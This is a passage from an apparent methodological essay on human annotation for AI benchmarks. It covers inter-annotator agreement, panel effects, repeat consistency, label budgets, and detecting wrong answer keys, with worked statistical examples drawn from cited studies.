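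It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the written guidelines, because after four meetings two people may share conventions that nobody wrote down. If a new pair reached a similar kappa on fresh dialogues using only the guidelines, that would be much better evidence that the guidelines themselves improve agreement.

Guidelines can also raise agreement by narrowing the question. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with an unstated premise, Krippendorff's alpha for three annotators rose from 0.018 to 0.454 over three sets of texts. The sharpest rise came after a new rule limited the task to controversial content. In a preference benchmark, telling annotators to choose whichever response has fewer factual errors would probably raise kappa, but the benchmark would then measure factual accuracy instead of preference.

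### Better annotators, or different ones

Practice doesn't necessarily make annotators agree more. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labelled techniques of social influence in the same material before and after the main annotation, so any change in agreement could not come from easier items. Alpha rose from 0.319 to 0.327, which was not statistically significant. It rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among experts and was flat among non-experts. The annotators did get faster. The average alpha between each annotator's old and new labels was just 0.442, so many of the differences between annotators may come from people who would not give the same answer twice.

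Changing the panel can have a much larger effect. A new annotator joined the third round of *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), and exact agreement on whether a text was stigmatising fell to 39%. The newcomer labelled 66.7% of items stigmatising, while the two returning annotators did so for 30.0% and 24.7%. If all three labelled the same items, these rates mean the newcomer disagreed with one colleague on at least 37% of them and with the other on at least 42%. Reporting each annotator's label shares can reveal this kind of problem, but not who was right, since the newcomer may have noticed stigma that the others missed.

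Removing an annotator also needs care. In the study of unstated premises, alpha fell to 0.310 in the fourth set. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* reports that one annotator had worked inconsistently in every phase, possibly from overload, and did not take part in the final campaign. But in the fourth set that annotator had a kappa of 0.746 with one of the other two, so the low alpha suggests that the third annotator disagreed with both.

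### Annotators who yield to one another

In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 240 web requests, 200 of which contain attack code. For the part on what an attack is meant to do, they report weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for scores that are close. It was 0.22 to 0.41 when three experts worked blind, 0.53 to 0.65 after they relabelled with more concrete scoring rules, and 0.93 to 0.97 after feedback towards consensus and discussion.

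Sun, Yao and colleagues rightly say that the last range only describes convergence and isn't independent evidence of reliability. For independent evidence, they rely on a fourth expert who reviewed 200 entries. Weighted kappa between this expert and the agreed scores was 0.71 to 0.92, depending on the part of the score. As with the fourth expert in the HEART-Bench audit, this is weaker evidence if the expert saw the agreed scores first.

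In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024), groups of three annotators used a five-point scale to rate how satisfied a user had been with a conversation. They then reconsidered the conversations on which they had disagreed.

| Stage | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Independent ratings | −0.13 |
| After learning that they disagreed | 0.18 |
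| After seeing the others' original ratings | 0.40 |
| After a joint discussion | 0.96 |

Kappa rose even before anyone saw another person's rating. Rereading may have helped, but sending back only disputed items raises kappa on its own. Suppose three people choose between two options by tossing coins. They are unanimous on 25% of items, and kappa is zero. If they toss again on the other 75%, they will be unanimous on 44% of all items and kappa will be 0.25. After another pass it will be 0.44. Agreement can only go up because the unanimous items are never reopened, even though nobody's judgment has improved. The real annotators had to write down reasons for their decisions and surely did better than chance, but readers can't tell how much of the rise came from better judgment.

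The users had also rated their own conversations, which provides an outside standard. Where two annotators originally agreed and one dissented, the user's rating matched the majority 48% of the time and the dissenter 37% of the time. A discussion that ends in a single rating loses much of the information in the dissenting ratings. Annotators don't always simply conform to the majority, though. One who had given a lower rating than the other two had a moderate chance of persuading them, which Chu and colleagues attribute to signs of dissatisfaction that this annotator had noticed.

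When a task has known answers, developers can check whether annotators converge on the right ones. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), annotators revised their own and each other's answers. Agreement (alpha) rose from 0.685 to 0.731 on one task, and the paper also reports that revision improved the answers. A preference benchmark usually has no known answers, so the best substitute is to collect votes from new annotators who haven't seen the earlier ones.

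### Reviewers who flag more, then less

*WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026) presents a benchmark of stereotypes about veterans and people displaced within their own country. Most items are triplets: a stereotype, a sentence that counters it and an unrelated sentence about the same group. In the first round, 16 annotators flagged a problem in 9.4% of their 2,622 reviews. In the second, 34 annotators flagged a problem in 21.4% of their 933 reviews.

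The second round included all 223 triplets flagged in the first, which probably explains only a small part of its higher flag rate. In the first round, when one reviewer flagged a triplet, a second reviewer flagged it only about 13% of the time, compared with 9.5% for triplets in general (calculated from the published agreement). Even a round made up entirely of flagged triplets would therefore have had a flag rate of about 13% by the original standard. The rest of the increase probably came from stricter reviewers or from the new annotation app, which replaced a shared spreadsheet and drew attention to one specific question on each card.

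Raw agreement fell from 83.4% to 49.7% between the rounds, and the selection of items matters much more here. The 49.7% covers only the 177 triplets that at least two people reviewed in the later round. The app mostly asked for another review when somebody had flagged the triplet, so this sample has a far higher share of disputed items than the whole benchmark.

Annotators also rejected less as sessions went on. They rejected 31.3% of the first five cards in a session but 6.9% of cards after the fiftieth, and the median time per card fell from 44 to 17 seconds. Makovska and colleagues note that people who do long sessions tend to reject less anyway, but each of the six most active annotators rejected fewer triplets after their 20th card than before it. Item order may also have contributed, because the app showed disputed triplets first.

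Tired reviewers can make raw agreement look better by rejecting fewer items. Two reviewers who each reject 31.3% of items at random agree on 57% of them. If they each reject 6.9% at random, they agree on 87%, but kappa is zero in both cases.

*WarBias* included control items to detect inattention. About one card in ten had a planted error, such as a sentence that didn't counter the stereotype, and reviewers caught the error in 79.8% of 109 attempts. Since the control cards appeared at unpredictable points, comparing early and late catch rates would help separate tiredness from the order of the other items, but this would take more than 109 attempts. The first round had no control cards, so they can't show whether the second group was more careful. The cards also changed the attentiveness they measured, because the app immediately explained any error that a reviewer missed.

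### Adding votes only where annotators disagree

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), people checked AI-written answers against a source text, sentence by sentence. For the first third of the benchmark, two annotators labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more voted, and if fewer than three of the four votes matched, another two voted.

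This procedure uses votes efficiently. After training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. At that accuracy, with two options and independent errors, the procedure would need an average of 2.96 votes per item and get 90% of items right, if a coin flip decides the remaining ties. Collecting three votes on every item would use slightly more votes and get 87% right.

Its weakness is that voting stops when the first two annotators make the same mistake. Chen and colleagues found that 11% of the labels on which two annotators agreed were wrong. If the annotators' mistakes were independent, about 8% would be wrong with two options, and fewer with the four labels used in the study. Their mistakes were therefore probably not all independent, so the agreed items need the same random recheck as OSReward's unanimous verdicts.

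Adding votes this way also complicates kappa. Items with four or six votes received the extra votes because the first two annotators disagreed, so a kappa calculated on those items alone would be far too low. A kappa calculated on the first two votes for every item would be fair. Chen and colleagues instead report a kappa of 0.46 for cases with three independent votes. They collected three votes per item for the rest of the benchmark, after removing several weak annotators, so the figure probably reflects agreement among the remaining annotators.

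### Finding weak annotators without a key

To choose whom to remove, Chen and colleagues used a model that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It estimates the right labels and each annotator's error rates together, using only the votes:

1. For each item, treat the vote shares as provisional probabilities. If two of three annotators chose A, then A has a probability of two thirds.
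2. For each annotator, estimate how often they choose each label when the right one is A, and how often when it is B. Also estimate how common A and B are overall.
3. Recalculate the probabilities for each item, giving more weight to votes from annotators with lower estimated error rates.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

In the third step, the probability that the right label for an item is $k$ is proportional to

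$$\pi_k \prod_a \theta_a(v_a \mid k)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the overall share of label $k$, $v_a$ is annotator $a$'s vote, and $\theta_a(v_a \mid k)$ is the estimated chance that this annotator votes that way when $k$ is right.

Suppose A and B are equally common, one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. If the first votes A and the others vote B, the probability of these votes is $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144$ when A is correct and $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$ when B is correct. A therefore has an 80% probability of being correct, even though two of the three annotators chose B.

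The model assumes that annotators' errors are independent among items with the same correct label. If two of three annotators copy each other, they will look reliable and the third, who worked independently, will look weak. In preference data, someone with an unusual but consistent taste also looks like a weak annotator. Removing that person would raise kappa but make the panel less representative. The model is safer for questions with a right answer, such as whether a source supports a sentence.

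### A pilot with discussion, then new pairs

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained the reward model in *Reward Lightning* on pairs of videos. Five professional annotators rated many of these pairs for motion, match to the prompt and visual quality. They first rated a pilot batch of 200 pairs independently, discussed their conflicts, and repeated this until agreement stabilised. Fleiss' kappa was then 0.68 on 1,000 held-out pairs, with a 95% margin of 0.03.

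Because the 1,000 pairs were new, the annotators couldn't repeat answers they had settled on in the pilot. Using a fresh sample also keeps a team from mistaking a lucky batch for progress. With 200 pairs, the margin of error would be about 0.07, so a team that stopped at its first good batch could easily overstate its agreement.

The annotation appendix gives no kappas for the pilot, so readers can't see whether discussion raised agreement. It is also unclear whether the 0.68 refers to the ratings or to the win, tie or loss labels that Cheng and colleagues derived from them. They mixed in 5% "honeypot" pairs to test attention and discarded the data of anyone who failed. These pairs catch careless annotators, but passing them doesn't show good judgment on close comparisons.

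The kappa of 0.68 measures how well this team agreed after its discussions. Cheng and colleagues recruited five other experts to compare their finished video generator with competing ones. If those experts had also labelled some of the 1,000 pairs using only the written criteria, their votes would have shown whether the agreement extends beyond the original team.

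## MultiPref and whether another panel would choose the same answers

MultiPref is one of the few preference data sets that can show whether a second panel would choose the same answers; most others have labels from only one panel. It has 10,461 comparisons between answers from six AI models, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. In *Whose Gold?*, Anik Jha compared the crowdworkers' labels with the experts'. Jha also tried to use PRISM and HelpSteer2 but couldn't, because no two people rated the same conversation in PRISM, and HelpSteer2's release gave combined scores without identifying the annotators.

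### Two panels that each agree

The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of MultiPref's comparisons, although its developers assumed that annotators within a group don't differ from each other. To avoid split votes, Jha first looked at the 2,885 comparisons (27.6%) on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. Kappa within each pair is 1 on these comparisons, but the experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of them. The two pairs chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one pair chose a winner while the other called the answers equal.

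Including the remaining comparisons requires a rule for split pairs, and the results depend heavily on which rule is used.

| If a pair splits | Labels differ | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the comparison out | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| Call it a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% |
| Prefer B, then a tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% |
| Prefer A, then a tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% |
| Prefer A, then B, then a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% |

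The figures of 9.2% and 2.5% describe the same comparisons. If a split counts as a tie, the two experts and the two crowdworkers can choose opposite winners only when each pair is unanimous. That happened on about 265 comparisons, or 9.2% of 2,885 and 2.5% of 10,461 (calculated from the published percentages). Much of the 29.8% results from the rule used to calculate it. When one expert prefers A and the other prefers B, the rule records A as the experts' choice. If both crowdworkers prefer B, the comparison counts as a reversal, even though one expert agreed with them.

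The result on unanimous items also appears in MT-Bench, another set of human votes on chatbot answers. On 246 of its comparisons, the benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts were each unanimous but named opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

These reversals could occur even if experts and crowdworkers had the same tastes. Suppose all four annotators come from one population in which 80% of people prefer answer A. Both pairs are unanimous with probability $(0.8^2 + 0.2^2)^2 = 0.462$, and they are unanimous for opposite answers with probability $2 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2^2 = 0.051$. Opposite winners would then turn up on 11% of the unanimous items, slightly more than in MultiPref. A second pair of experts would have shown how often two panels from the same pool conflict, but MultiPref has only one.

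The models' win rates are better evidence of a difference. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed them by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, so chance alone would produce shifts of about one point (a rough calculation from the published counts). The two groups probably differ slightly in taste.

### Why the ranking of six models didn't change

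Despite the reversals, expert and crowd labels produced the same ranking of the six models under every rule in the table except "A, then a tie, then B", which changed the positions of four models. Jha attributes that exception to an imbalance in the data, where B wins 1.78 times as often as A.

Reversals can cancel out in an average. Suppose a model appears in 1,000 comparisons and a new panel reverses 92 of them. If 50 reversals help the model and 42 hurt it, its win rate rises by only 0.8 percentage points.

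A shift like this is more likely to change the ranking when models are close. Jha estimates that two models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping places when the panel changes. The gaps between neighbouring models in MultiPref were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, and the closest pair had a 38% chance of swapping.

Jha also resampled the comparisons, and the two rankings differed in 28% of the samples. That 28% can't be the chance that a new panel would change the order, because the chance of any swap is at least as high as the chance of one particular swap. Resampling reuses the same annotators' labels, so it presumably misses some of the variation new annotators would bring.

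To estimate how stable larger leaderboards would be, Jha spaced models evenly over the same range of win rates. The chance of at least one change in the ranking was 28% for six models, 86% for ten and 99.97% for twenty. Jha trusts the larger figures because the 28% matches the resampling result, but the match is probably a coincidence, since the real gaps were uneven and the same formula gives about 61% when applied to them. Leaderboards with closely bunched models may therefore be even less stable than these estimates suggest, although a swap between two models one point apart rarely matters.

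Developers of a benchmark that ranks models therefore need to know whether the gaps between models are larger than the shifts a new panel would cause. In MultiPref, the 11.1-point lead is large enough, but the 0.8-point lead isn't. When developers instead use the labels to decide whether a model answered a particular item correctly, or to train a reward model, each reversal changes an item's score or a training example, and averaging doesn't offset it.

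An AI judge's measured accuracy also depends on which panel supplied the labels. All three judges that Jha tested agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. One matched 53.8% of the crowd labels and 46.9% of the expert labels. Noisier expert labels could explain part of the gap.

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) tested rankings by dropping some annotators at random and ranking the systems again. Rankings based on majority votes changed for MT-Bench, where annotators were unanimous on only 16.6% of answers, but not for a data set on abusive conversations, where they were unanimous on 78.4%. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the second data set compares only two systems, so their order has little room to change. The MT-Bench figure also understates agreement, apparently because each vote between two answers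 became a separate label for each answer. An answer that beat a weak opponent and lost to a strong one therefore looks disputed even if everyone agreed on both comparisons.

### Asking the same person again

Two annotators may disagree because their tastes differ or because each of them would answer differently on another day. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate these causes by splitting the error of annotator $i$ on item $j$ in session $t$ into three parts:

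$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the item, $\rho_i$ is the annotator's stable tendency, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is variation within the same annotator, for example from tiredness. A new panel changes both $\rho$ and $\sigma$, whereas asking the same person again changes only $\sigma$ and so shows how much disagreement would remain if everyone had the same tastes.

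*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like answers that use remembered facts about them, includes a test of whether people repeat their own choices. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". This difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance.

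The repeat rate limits how well any model can do. Suppose there are two options and a person gives their usual answer with probability $q$ each time. The chance $r$ of giving the same answer twice is then

$$r = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2r-1}}{2}$$

A repeat rate of 68.0% gives $q = 0.80$, so even a model that always predicted each person's usual choice would match a single recorded answer only 80% of the time, and less if some choices were steadier than others. For strong preferences the limit is about 85%. The study tested its reward model only on strong preferences because of their higher repeat rate, and the model predicted 72.8% of them correctly. That is only about 12 points below the limit, but the test leaves out the choices that people found close.

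Ghafouri and colleagues found more extreme cases in PRISM. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" three times on a 100-point scale and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such ratings express no preference, and propose three levels of testing to find them.

| Level | Extra cost | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | 5–10% | Annotators repeat 5–8% of their items, at least 20 items later and preferably in another session |
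| Targeted | 15–25% | Different annotators also see differently worded versions of 10–15% of the items |
| Research-grade | 50% or more | Annotators repeat 20–30% of the items after one or two weeks and judge both wordings of some. Developers also vary the item order, compare groups of annotators and interview 10 to 20 people |

The lightweight level would suit most benchmarks, but small ones need a higher repeat rate. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person, but 5–8% of the 176 items in the HEART-Bench audit would be only 9 to 14. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of consistency. If someone is consistent on 80% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points.

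Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that consistent answers can measure the wrong thing. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will reliably repeat their choices. If the whole panel reads the word that way, its repeat rate and kappa will be high, but a panel that takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" may choose different answers.

### One label on more items

Extra labels cost money that could pay for more items. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that collecting one label on each of many items is better than taking a majority vote on fewer items when the aim is to find the better of two classifiers. A classifier here is any model that chooses between two labels, so the result can apply to a reward model choosing between two responses.

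A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose one model is more accurate than the other by a margin $\epsilon$, and each label is correct with probability $q$. For each item, count +1 if only the better model matches the label, −1 if only the worse model does, and 0 otherwise. The average is $(2q-1)\epsilon$, so accurate labels make the better model's lead easier to see. Collecting three labels per item and taking the majority multiplies this average by

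$$1 + 2q(1-q) \leq 1.5$$

But the same budget now covers only a third as many items. Random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so it grows by a factor of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, which is more than the lead grows.

For example, suppose two models are right 80% and 75% of the time, labels are right 70% of the time, and the budget is 3,000 labels. If the models' errors are independent, collecting one label per item identifies the better model about 97% of the time, compared with about 94% for three labels per item and about 92% for five (calculated from Dorner and Hardt's formulas with a normal approximation).

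The full proof covers any odd number of labels but applies only to sufficiently large budgets. For smaller ones, Dorner and Hardt checked nearly five billion combinations of values by computer and found no convincing exception. The theorem also depends on several assumptions:

- Each item has two possible labels, and a randomly drawn annotator is more likely to be right than wrong.
- Annotators judge independently, and new items cost little compared with labels.
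- Label errors don't systematically favour the worse model, and majority voting doesn't improve the labels mainly where that helps the better one.

In this theorem, the "right" answer is the one that most of the annotator population would choose. If crowdworkers like long answers more than experts do, single crowd labels on 10,000 items will rank the models very precisely by crowdworkers' preferences, and adding items can't correct for the difference from experts' preferences.

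The theorem also assumes that each label comes from a new, randomly drawn annotator. If three employees label the whole benchmark, their personal tendencies won't average out, no matter how large it is. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) similarly found that accounting for raters' behaviour makes differences between models less statistically certain, so developers need a larger budget to establish them.

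Experiments with human ratings support what the theorem implies for rankings. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), studies with one rating per document gave consistently more stable rankings than studies with two ratings each on half as many documents.

### When more than ten raters help

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a Google Research post, seems to give the opposite advice. It says that one, three or five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often require more than ten. The simulations behind the post, reported in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), mostly agree with the theorem when the measure is accuracy against the majority vote.

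Pandita and colleagues simulated votes based on real data sets, compared two models they knew differed, and looked for the smallest budget that could detect the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table shows the best number of labels per item at that budget. Total variation measures how far a model's answers are from the full spread of human opinion. For example, if people split 60–40 and the model's answers split 90–10, total variation is 0.3.

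| Data set | Possible labels | Best number for accuracy | Best number for total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2 | 1 | 120 |
| Offensive content | 2 | 2 | 140 |
| Chatbot safety | 3 | 1 | 80 |
| Tweets about jobs, question 1 | 5 | 1 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, question 3 | 12 | 100 | 240 |

The case for more than ten raters thus comes mainly from measures of the spread of opinion. It applies to benchmarks that test whether a model can predict how people's votes will divide, as *Rethinking Ground Truth* does for disputed questions. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even the few test sets that publish several individual responses per item don't have enough of them.

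The best number of votes for accuracy also depends on the number of possible labels. In simulations where one label was more common than the others, it was one vote with two possible labels, two votes with three labels, four with four, ten with five and 80 with twelve. The single-label theorem covers only two possible labels, so it may not hold for a benchmark like HEART-Bench, which has four options per item.

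The very large numbers in the table aren't practical targets for a real benchmark. For toxic comments, the smallest sufficient budget was 1,000 labels, which would cover only about eight comments at 120 labels per comment. For the last question about jobs, the smallest sufficient budget would cover a single tweet. This can work in a simulation, where every item comes from the same statistical distribution, but eight real comments would leave out most of what a benchmark should test. Pandita and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't checked their results by collecting new data.

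### Why checking a key takes several votes

A ranking can be right even if many labels are wrong, as long as the errors average out. But someone checking an answer key needs to know which labels are wrong, or at least how many.

Suppose 10% of the keys in a two-option benchmark are wrong, and annotators independently choose the right answer 80% of the time. A single vote will conflict with the key on 26% of items, but the key will be wrong on only 31% of those. When three annotators all vote against the key, it will be wrong 88% of the time, and when five do, 99% of the time.

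Single votes can't even show how many keys are wrong overall. Votes would also conflict with the key 26% of the time if every key were right and annotators were right 74% of the time. A second vote on each item helps to tell these cases apart, because two annotators would agree on 68% of items in the first case and 62% in the second. The formula for repeat rates also works for two equally accurate annotators, and it turns 68% agreement into an accuracy of $q = 0.80$. If $m$ is the share of votes that match the key, the share of wrong keys is

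$$e = \frac{q-m}{2q-1} = \frac{0.80-0.74}{0.60} = 0.10$$

This assumes that annotators err independently and find all items equally difficult. It also requires votes that were not used to make the answer key, which rules out the original votes in a benchmark like PersonaFeedback.

Dorner and Hardt recommend that benchmark designers collect several labels on a small sample to find unclear instructions and see how the choice of annotators affects the labels. They also make an exception to the single-label rule when a model's exact accuracy matters more than its rank. If labels are right 70% of the time, a model that is right 90% of the time will score 66% against them.

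Developers can combine the two approaches. With 3,000 labels, they could build a benchmark of 1,400 items, choose 200 at random for three panels of three people to label, and collect one label on each of the other 1,200. If two of the panels came from the same pool and the third from a different one, developers could also make the comparison that MultiPref lacks. With 200 items, a reversal rate of about 9% would have a margin of error of four percentage points.

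## Items on which no annotator finds the answer

The difficulty floor, the share of items on which no annotator chooses the key, can be zero, as in the HEART-Bench audit. When it isn't, developers have to find out why, because an item on the floor can have any of these causes:

- The key is wrong, and one of the distractors is better.
- The key and a distractor are equally good, and all the votes happened to go to the distractor.
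- The item leaves out information that the person who chose the key had.
- The annotators share a bias, such as a liking for long responses, that leads them away from a sound key.
- The item is hard, and the annotators missed something that a better informed or more careful reader would notice.
- The annotators would normally get the item right, but all of them slipped.

There may also be no good response to choose, as in the 20 PairPref situations where both annotators rejected every reply.

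When an item has two equally good answers, annotators usually split between them, and rarely does everyone miss the key. If four annotators each choose between the two answers at random, all four will miss the key only 6% of the time. *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark of over 8,000 seven-option questions about UK public health guidance. Experts reviewed 800 of them and estimated that 5.5% of the benchmark is ambiguous or invalid, mostly because a distractor is as good as the key. The models still chose the key on about 60% of the invalid questions. Four independent annotators with that accuracy would all miss the key on only 2.6% of those questions, so a benchmark can have many label errors and almost no items that every annotator misses.

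### How often chance puts an item on the floor

The expected number of items that no annotator answers correctly depends on how many annotators label each item, how many options they choose from and how accurate they are.

| Annotators | Options | Items with no vote for the key |
|---|---|---|
| Four who guess | 4 | 31.6% |
| Three who guess | 2 | 12.5% |
| Five who guess | 2 | 3.1% |
| Four who are independently right 80% of the time | any number | 0.16% |

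If four annotators guessed at random on 150 four-option items, all four would miss about 47 of them, because the chance that all four miss any one item is $(3/4)^4$, or about 32%. If each were right 80% of the time and they made their mistakes independently, that chance would fall to $0.2^4$, or 0.16%, and there would probably be no items that all four missed. Counts of these items aren't comparable between panels of different sizes, because each extra annotator is another chance for someone to pick the right answer.

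### How likely is a wrong key?

Suppose that 2% of the keys in a four-option benchmark are wrong and that four annotators are each right 80% of the time on ordinary items. When the key is wrong, someone may still choose it by mistake, so suppose that all four avoid a wrong key 80% of the time. If every other item is ordinary, the probability that an item on the floor has a wrong key is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.8}{0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.98 \times 0.2^4} = 0.91$$

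On these assumptions, a developer could treat nearly every item on the floor as a mistake in the key. But real benchmarks have hard items too. If a tenth of the items with sound keys are hard, and each annotator is right on only 30% of those, a benchmark of 1,000 items would look like this:

| Type of item | Number | Expected on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | 20 | 16.0 |
| Sound key, hard | 98 | 23.5 |
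| Sound key, ordinary | 882 | 1.4 |

Of the 41 items on which no annotator gives the keyed answer, only 16 (39%) now have a wrong key, down from 91%. The error rate and the annotators' accuracy on ordinary items are unchanged, so the hard items account for the whole drop.

Developers don't know in advance how many hard items they have, but the votes on other items give an indication. Hard items often get exactly one correct vote from four annotators, while ordinary items seldom do. In the example, about 67 of the 1,000 items would have exactly one vote for the key, compared with about 29 if there were no hard items. (Both figures assume that the four wrongly keyed items that escape the floor get one vote each.)

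Adding annotators helps to separate hard items from items with a wrong key, but only if the annotators err independently. With ten annotators, 97% of the hard items will have at least one annotator who finds the answer. If annotators pick the truly best response 80% of the time and spread their other votes evenly, a wrong key will still get no votes about half the time. The probability that an item has a wrong key, given that no annotator chose the keyed answer, then rises to about 78%.

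### Where the wrong votes went

If the key is wrong and a distractor is clearly better, most annotators should choose that distractor. If the item is hard or lacks information, annotators may guess, and their votes will scatter. The table continues the example with hard items and assumes that mistakes spread evenly over the other options.

| How the four votes fell on the three distractors | Probability that the key is wrong |
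|---|---|
| All four on one | 90% |
| Three on one, one on another | 44% |
| Two on one, two on another | 12% |
| Two on one, one on each of the others | 7% |

The calculation depends on hard items having no especially tempting distractor. Suppose instead that on each hard item 30% of people choose the key, 60% choose one distractor and 5% choose each of the other two. Six in seven wrong votes then go to the same distractor, as on an item with a wrong key, and even four votes for one distractor leave the probability that the key is wrong at about 40%. Votes concentrated on one distractor are therefore a sign of either a wrong key or a shared bias.

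Questions that every AI model misses can reflect faulty answer keys or errors the models share. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 medical questions, and all twelve missed 107 of them. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models chose the same wrong option. A review found the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107. So on at least 29 questions, eight or more models chose the same wrong option even though the review didn't fault the key (calculated from the published counts).

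*MMGist* (2026), a benchmark of questions with images, uses patterns like these to select items for review. Its rules flag an item if every model fails, if more than half of the answers agree on something other than the key, or if the answers are widely scattered. The rules flagged 5,477 of 8,831 items. After review by five AI judges and then human experts, 1,569 of the flagged items (29%) were confirmed as flawed and removed. Deleting every flagged item would have removed more than two usable items for each flawed one.

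With two options, every wrong vote goes to the only distractor, so the votes contain no such clue. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a competition in which systems judged which of two stories was more like a third, the organisers re-inspected challenging items and found highly ambiguous cases but no clearly wrong keys. Yet they estimate that at most 89% of the keys match the answer an ideal annotator would give. Both can be true, because inspection can't establish that a key is wrong when the case for either story is about equally good. The organisers were also checking their own labels, which may have affected what they found.

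For pairs, developers can get some of the missing information by asking annotators how strong their preference is. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could answer "about the same" or say that one response was slightly or much better. If all five annotators call the distractor much better, they probably weren't choosing at random between equal responses, but the key may still be wrong or the annotators may share a bias.

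### What happens when 66 classifiers all fail

Image recognition provides the best measurements of how wrong labels build up among items that every annotator or model gets wrong. Some benchmark developers make tests harder by keeping only the images that existing models get wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) studied how this affects the labels, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs that each have one of 1,000 labels. People had already relabelled all of these images twice for other researchers. Guo ran 66 image classifiers trained on ImageNet labels and used the more recent relabelling to count wrong labels among the images that the classifiers got wrong.

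| Classifiers that miss the image | Images | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Any number, including none | 50,000 | 11.1% |
| At least 40 of 66 | 7,303 | 38% |
| At least 50 of 66 | 5,735 | 42% |
| All 66 | 1,892 | 61% |

Another 26% of the images that all 66 classifiers missed had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier might have named a different one. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object, which is the kind of image a developer would hope to find.

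In the older relabelling, 69% of these images have wrong original labels. For 14% of all images, the two relabellings disagree on whether the original label is right, so neither figure is exact. But this disagreement is far too small to explain why the error rate is so much higher among these images than overall.

Guo describes the effect with a formula. If $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, $c$ the share of wrongly labelled images that every classifier misses and $f$ the share of all images that every classifier misses, then the share of wrong labels among the missed images is

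$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

When classifiers are more likely to miss a wrongly labelled image than a correctly labelled one, wrong labels become more common among the images that every classifier misses. Each time Guo tightened the test enough to halve the number of remaining images, the share with wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4.

The 1,892 images found by the strictest test include only about a fifth of all the wrong labels in ImageNet (calculated from the published counts). For the other wrong labels, at least one of the 66 classifiers gave the same wrong answer as the key. Some of these matches may be luck, and some may occur because the classifiers learned from similar mistakes in their training labels.

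The effect also appears in CIFAR-10, a simpler image collection, where only 0.8% of labels are wrong but they make up about half of the few images that remain after the strictest tests. Audits in other fields found something similar. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, in an audit of programming problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, experts reviewed the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and recommended keeping only four unchanged.

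### What carries over to human panels

The formula applies to people as well as classifiers. In the example with hard items, $\pi$ is 2%, $c$ is 80% and $f$ is 4.1%, which gives the same 39% as before. As with classifiers, a panel's unanimous failures will contain a higher share of wrong keys than the benchmark as a whole, provided that annotators miss wrong keys more often than sound ones.

The 61% doesn't carry over to human annotation of preference items. Guo used 66 classifiers, while a human panel usually has three to five members and will miss many more sound items by chance. The classifiers also chose among 1,000 labels. When Guo replayed a published test that restricts the choice to 200 of them, 24.1% of the surviving images had a wrong label, compared with the 60.4% predicted by the pattern from the other tests. A preference item has only two or four options, which is much further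 from the original setting.

A more basic difference is that ImageNet labels describe something visible, so people could check the picture when the classifiers failed. In a preference benchmark, the only check on the annotators is usually more annotators, who may share the same bias.

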